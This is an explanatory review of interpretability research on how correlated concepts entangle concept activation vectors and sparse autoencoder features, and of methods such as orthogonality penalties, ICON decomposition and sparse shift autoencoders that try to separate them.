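*Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) defines a CAV as entangled with a second concept if images with that concept always score higher on the CAV than images without it. In practice, the researchers fitted several CAVs for each concept and compared their average cosines.

Networks were trained on three sets of generated images of coloured, textured shapes. When every combination was equally likely, the vectors for "red" and "triangle" showed no positive association. When only triangles could be red, the cosine between the two vectors was slightly positive. When red and triangles always occurred together, the two vectors were nearly as similar as two vectors for the same concept. The vectors for mutually exclusive colours often had negative cosines with each other, so the vector for "red" also meant "not blue" and "not green".

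Entangled vectors can make an explanation misleading. In the dataset where only triangles could be red, one class consisted of images containing a striped triangle. The TCAV scores were high for "striped" and "triangle", which define the class, but also for "red". Nicolson and colleagues thought the network was unlikely to have used redness, because it classified all 2,374 test images of this class correctly. But red was evidence of a triangle in these images, so the network could have given it some weight and still classified every image correctly. Recolouring the triangles would test this more directly.

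Nicolson and colleagues also examined a network that detects melanoma, using vectors for clinical features such as regular and irregular blood vessels. With a random comparison set, the vectors separated images with only 50% to 65% accuracy. Using images that doctors had marked as lacking the feature raised this to 60% to 75%, but it also gave opposite features similar vectors. The vector for irregular vessels was the only one that had a positive cosine with the vector for regular vessels, probably because both had the same comparison images. The TCAV scores still looked medically sensible, since irregular features appeared to favour a diagnosis of cancer. The researchers concluded that these scores couldn't be interpreted, and they recommend checking that the vectors for related concepts relate to one another as expected.

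### Forcing the vectors apart

Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, add a penalty on overlap while fitting the vectors. The network itself doesn't change. They minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CAV}} + \alpha\,\lVert CC^{\top} - I\rVert_F^2.$$

The first term measures how well the vectors fit the concept labels. The rows of $C$ are the vectors, so $CC^{\top}$ is a table of their cosines, and $I$ is what that table would be if the vectors were all perpendicular. A pair with a cosine of 0.8 adds $2 \times 0.8^2 = 1.28$ to the penalty. Researchers can give chosen pairs more or less weight.

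The main test used two image networks trained to recognise blond hair in CelebA. Without the penalty, "beard" and "mustache" had similar vectors, as did "smiling", "high cheekbones" and "mouth slightly open", while "mustache" and "makeup" pointed in opposite directions. With the penalty, the vectors became almost perfectly perpendicular, as expected, because they were trained to be. They still detected their concepts about as well on average, though detection improved most for "pale skin" and worsened most for "young". With a very large $\alpha$, the vectors stayed perpendicular but no longer detected their concepts well.

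Erogullari and colleagues then steered an image generator by adding the vector for "necktie" to its internal description of a face. In the example pictures they offer as evidence, the ordinary vector added a necktie but also a mustache and eyeglasses, while the adjusted vector added the necktie with much less change to the rest of the face.

A second steering test measured accuracy. The researchers stamped a date on 40% of the blond training images and 0.5% of the others, so a network could use the date as a shortcut. They also added a white box to 50% of the images with a date and 10% of those without. Subtracting the ordinary date vector made the network only slightly more accurate on test images with dates and much less accurate on clean ones. Subtracting the adjusted vector gave good accuracy on both. Perpendicular vectors are best suited to cases like this one, where the concepts are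 separate objects that happen to occur together.

Adjusting the vectors can't change how the network stores the concepts. Suppose it stores grade along (1, 0) and stage along (0.8, 0.6). In the closest perpendicular pair, the grade vector is about (0.89, −0.45). Moving one unit along that vector adds 1.49 units of grade and removes 0.75 units of stage, so the correction introduces a side effect.

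Zhou and Gerych's experiments also suggest that adjusting the vectors alone isn't enough. They added the vectors for ten of a photograph's attributes and used the sum to search for that photograph among 278. With jointly fitted vectors, the photograph was among the first five results 57.5% of the time. Replacing these vectors with the closest perpendicular set raised this to 65.7%. Training a small additional network to separate the concepts raised it to 72.8%, even though the resulting vectors still overlapped slightly. When they instead trained that network to separate the differences between averages, the search with jointly fitted vectors succeeded only 51.8% of the time, so reducing overlap that comes from the data can make the search less accurate.

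Separating the vectors also makes them worse at detecting concepts. On 174 concepts, the differences between averages had an average AUC of 0.907, compared with 0.868 for the separated vectors. A beard vector that includes some "necktie" detects beards better as long as the two occur together.

### Should related concepts have perpendicular vectors?

*Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) argues for perpendicular directions. If changing one concept must not affect a linear model's predictions for the others, the change has to be perpendicular to the directions that detect those other concepts. This requirement is reasonable for beards and neckties, because putting on a necktie doesn't change whether a man has a beard.

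The vectors for "black" and "dark colour" should not be fully separated, since steering towards "black" should also raise the score for "dark colour". A vector that added a smile but left the cheekbones unchanged would also produce an odd face. A penalty on every pair of concepts treats these links like the accidental one between a date and a white box. Erogullari and colleagues' pair weights could relax the penalty for real links, but someone would have to decide which links are real.

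The angle between two vectors also depends on how researchers fit them. In one language model, *From Stories to Features* (2026) reports a cosine of 0.943 between the vectors for warmth and empathy, whereas the median between warmth and 1,035 other concepts was 0.163. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) used a different method that first removes the correlations between the model's internal dimensions. It tested the prediction that a specific concept's vector equals its parent's vector plus a perpendicular part, which would make the cosine between the parent and the added part 0. On 120 pairs of mathematical concepts, that cosine was about −0.67, close to the −0.70 for unrelated concepts. With this method, even a concept and its parent had nearly perpendicular vectors. A large or small cosine therefore doesn't show on its own that a network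 has mixed two concepts or kept them apart.

### Dividing the credit between concepts

*ICON decomposition* describes a method for checking which concepts a network relies on. ICON (Independent Canonical Concepts) measures how much of the variation in a layer's activity each concept explains when the other concepts and the outcome are also taken into account. Testing each concept separately shows whether it can be detected from that activity.

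The method first finds the weighted combination of concepts and the weighted combination of activity that vary together most strongly. It subtracts this pair from the data and searches again, stopping when a new pair adds less than 1%. To divide each pair's credit among the concepts, it adds them to a regression one at a time, starting with the largest weight, and credits each with only the variation that the earlier ones didn't explain. It counts the rest as unexplained, so the shares for a layer add up to 100%.

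Suppose a layer contains a single quantity that tracks grade exactly, and that grade and stage have a correlation of 0.8. Tested separately, grade explains 100% of the variation and stage explains 64%. ICON correctly attributes 100% to grade and nothing to stage. But if the quantity is an equal blend of the two, either concept explains 90% by itself. ICON then attributes 90% to whichever concept comes first, which is a matter of chance, and 10% to the other. The paper acknowledges that the data can't determine which concept the shared variation belongs to, so giving it to the stronger concept is a convention chosen to reduce false alarms. A small ICON share is therefore weak evidence that a network hasn't mixed a concept with a correlated one.

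In simulated brain images, each concept could be changed directly to find out how much it mattered. On a scale from 0 (correct) to 1 (completely wrong), ICON's errors were 0.34 and 0.22 in the two layers before the output, compared with 0.52 and 0.39 for the best of seven alternatives. When the correlation between irrelevant and relevant concepts increased from 0 to 0.6, the importance that linear probes gave the irrelevant ones rose 8 to 12 times, while the importance ICON gave them hardly changed.

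The researchers also planted a known shortcut in skin-cancer images by adding the round black border of a microscope lens to some melanoma images. They trained ten networks, with the border on 0% to 90% of the melanoma images. Across these networks, the share ICON gave the border at the output, relative to the other listed concepts, rose from about 0% to 43%. For the network trained without the border, the share stayed below 1% in the last two layers, even when the border and melanoma had a 0.94 correlation in the images used for the check. Linear probes gave the border up to 12% for that network. These tests don't cover the equal blend, because the network used only one of the correlated concepts.

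The researchers then applied ICON to a network that identified binge drinkers from brain scans with 60.0% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. According to ICON, the person's sex influenced the output most. When they retrained the network on data in which sex and drinking were unrelated, accuracy fell to 53.3%.

For a network that estimates age from brain scans, linear probes gave high scores to employment status and sex, whereas ICON attributed about 77% of the output's variation to age and less than 1% to each of the other concepts. A separate statistical test found that, once age was known, the output still depended on the three concepts that ICON ranked highest after age, which didn't include employment status or sex. About 22% of the variation remained unexplained, either because a relevant concept wasn't on the list or because the network stores some information in a form that a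 linear method can't detect.

### Directions without labels

CAVs and ICON need labels for every concept. Researchers can look for concepts without labels by using a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Its encoder turns a network's activity into a longer list of numbers, called features, and its training keeps most of them at zero. Its decoder rebuilds the activity by adding up one direction for each active feature. Researchers hope each feature will correspond to one concept, and they name each feature by examining the inputs that activate it.

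Correlated concepts can undermine this. Using one feature for two concepts that usually occur together leaves more of the list at zero than using two does. *Feature Hedging* (2025) showed that SAEs with too few features for all the concepts can mix them in another way. It tested two concepts, with the second present in 20% of cases with the first and 10% of cases without it. With a weak penalty on active features, the SAE mixed the two, but with a strong penalty it didn't. An SAE with enough features learned both correctly.

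Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tested probes and SAEs on two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. They generated 382,459 sentences and labelled each for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. To correlate two concepts, such as positive sentiment and science, they repeated sentences that had both. This changed only the data used to train the probes and SAEs, not the language models. For each concept, they found the feature that tracked it best and recorded the correlation between that feature and the concept.

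Probes scored highest until the correlation between the concepts reached 0.9. Their scores were steady up to about 0.5 and then declined, as did those of SpADE, an SAE design that makes weaker assumptions about how concepts are arranged. The scores of sparse shift autoencoders (SSAEs) stayed steady up to 1.0.

### Learning from what changes

An SSAE learns from the difference in activity between two texts. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of descriptions of two round frames, one pretty, pink and matte and the other ugly, grey and metallic. The attractiveness, colour and finish change, but the shape and the object do not. The SSAE doesn't need labels for what changed. It learns directions that explain each difference with as few changes as possible.

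Suppose a third of the pairs differ only in grade, a third only in stage and a third in both. Describing a pair's differences then takes 1.33 directions on average, with one direction for grade and one for stage. If the SSAE learned the sum and difference of those directions instead, almost every pair would need two. The separate directions are therefore the simplest explanation, even if grade and stage usually change together.

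Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues prove that this works if the activity depends linearly on the concepts, the changes can take a continuous range of values, and, for any two concepts, each changes in some pairs where the other stays fixed. The concepts may still be correlated.

Mueller and colleagues say this theory predicts the steady SSAE scores, but the result at 1.0 goes beyond the theory, because two concepts that always occur together also always change together, unless some of the pairs are exceptions. The concepts they tested were also categories, not continuous quantities. Steady scores aren't necessarily high, and the researchers describe the scores in general as far from ideal.

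### Separate features with shared effects

By the DCI measures of disentanglement, most features in Mueller and colleagues' SAEs responded to only one concept, although each concept was spread over about ten features. To test whether they could change one concept at a time, the researchers set the best feature for a concept to five times its usual maximum and used probes on the last layer to measure how every concept's score changed.

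The intended concept usually became stronger, but so did many others. The table shows average selectivity (higher is better), which is the change in the intended concept divided by the total change in all the others.

| Autoencoder | Pythia, correlation 0.1 | Pythia, correlation 0.9 | Gemma, correlation 0.1 | Gemma, correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SAE | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
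| Top-K SAE | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| SSAE | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.36 |

In every case, the side effects added up to more than the intended effect. That total covers seven to nine other values, such as "past tense" or "fantasy", so each value changed by less than the ratio suggests. Raising the correlation from 0.1 to 0.9 lowered selectivity in only two of the six comparisons, so correlated training data can't be the main cause of the side effects. The features that detect a concept in a text may differ from those that control it in the output, as earlier research found.

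The features also didn't interfere with one another, since steering two at once had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects. But each feature still changed several concepts. The fact that two directions don't interact therefore doesn't necessarily mean that each controls only one concept, and neither does the fact that two CAVs are perpendicular. The experiment used simple generated sentences and four concepts, so it doesn't show how often such side effects occur in ordinary text.

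### When is a set of directions unique?

Training the same SAE twice, with different random starting points, can produce very different features. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) explains when the data determine a single set of features. Suppose that at most $s$ concepts are active at once and that the network's activity is a weighted sum of their directions. The directions are then unique, apart from their order and scale, if every group of $2s$ directions is linearly independent.

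Suppose the direction for a third concept were the sum of the directions for "black" and "round". If two concepts can be active at once, activity equal to that sum could mean either that an object is black and round or that only the third concept is present. The activity alone would not distinguish the two cases.

The theorem allows correlated concepts, but it assumes that any $s$ concepts can occur together and that data are unlimited. Mutually exclusive concepts violate the first assumption, as do pairs in which one concept entails the other. Ordinary SAEs also don't ensure that their directions meet the condition on groups of $2s$, although Squires and Ravikumar suggest that researchers could check this after training.

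Similar directions make it harder to guarantee a unique answer about which concepts are active. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) lists low similarity between directions as one condition that would let researchers work out which concepts are active, but notes that little is known about whether SAEs meet it. If the largest cosine between two directions is $\mu$, a standard result guarantees a unique answer only when fewer than $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + 1/\mu)$ concepts are active. With a cosine of 0.8, the guarantee covers just one active concept, though the answer may still be unique with more.

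Language models may pose the same problem in a different form. *Concept Component Analysis* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, a language model's activity is approximately a weighted sum of the logarithms of each concept's probability given the text. This holds however the concepts depend on one another. But many different sets of concepts could produce the same sums, so the paper must also assume that only a few concepts are active at a time. Even perfectly recovered log-probabilities would be correlated, because evidence for one concept changes the probability of any concept that depends on it.

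All of these methods assume that the network stores concepts along straight directions. *Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) proves that if a classifier's internal layer has at least as many dimensions as there are independent factors affecting the label, the best possible network stores those factors linearly, though possibly as blends. If the layer has fewer dimensions, the best network is generally nonlinear. In the paper's simulations with eight factors, a nonlinear encoder outperformed a linear one with two, four or six dimensions but had no advantage with eight or ten. A layer that is too small may therefore have no straight direction that corresponds to grade or stage.
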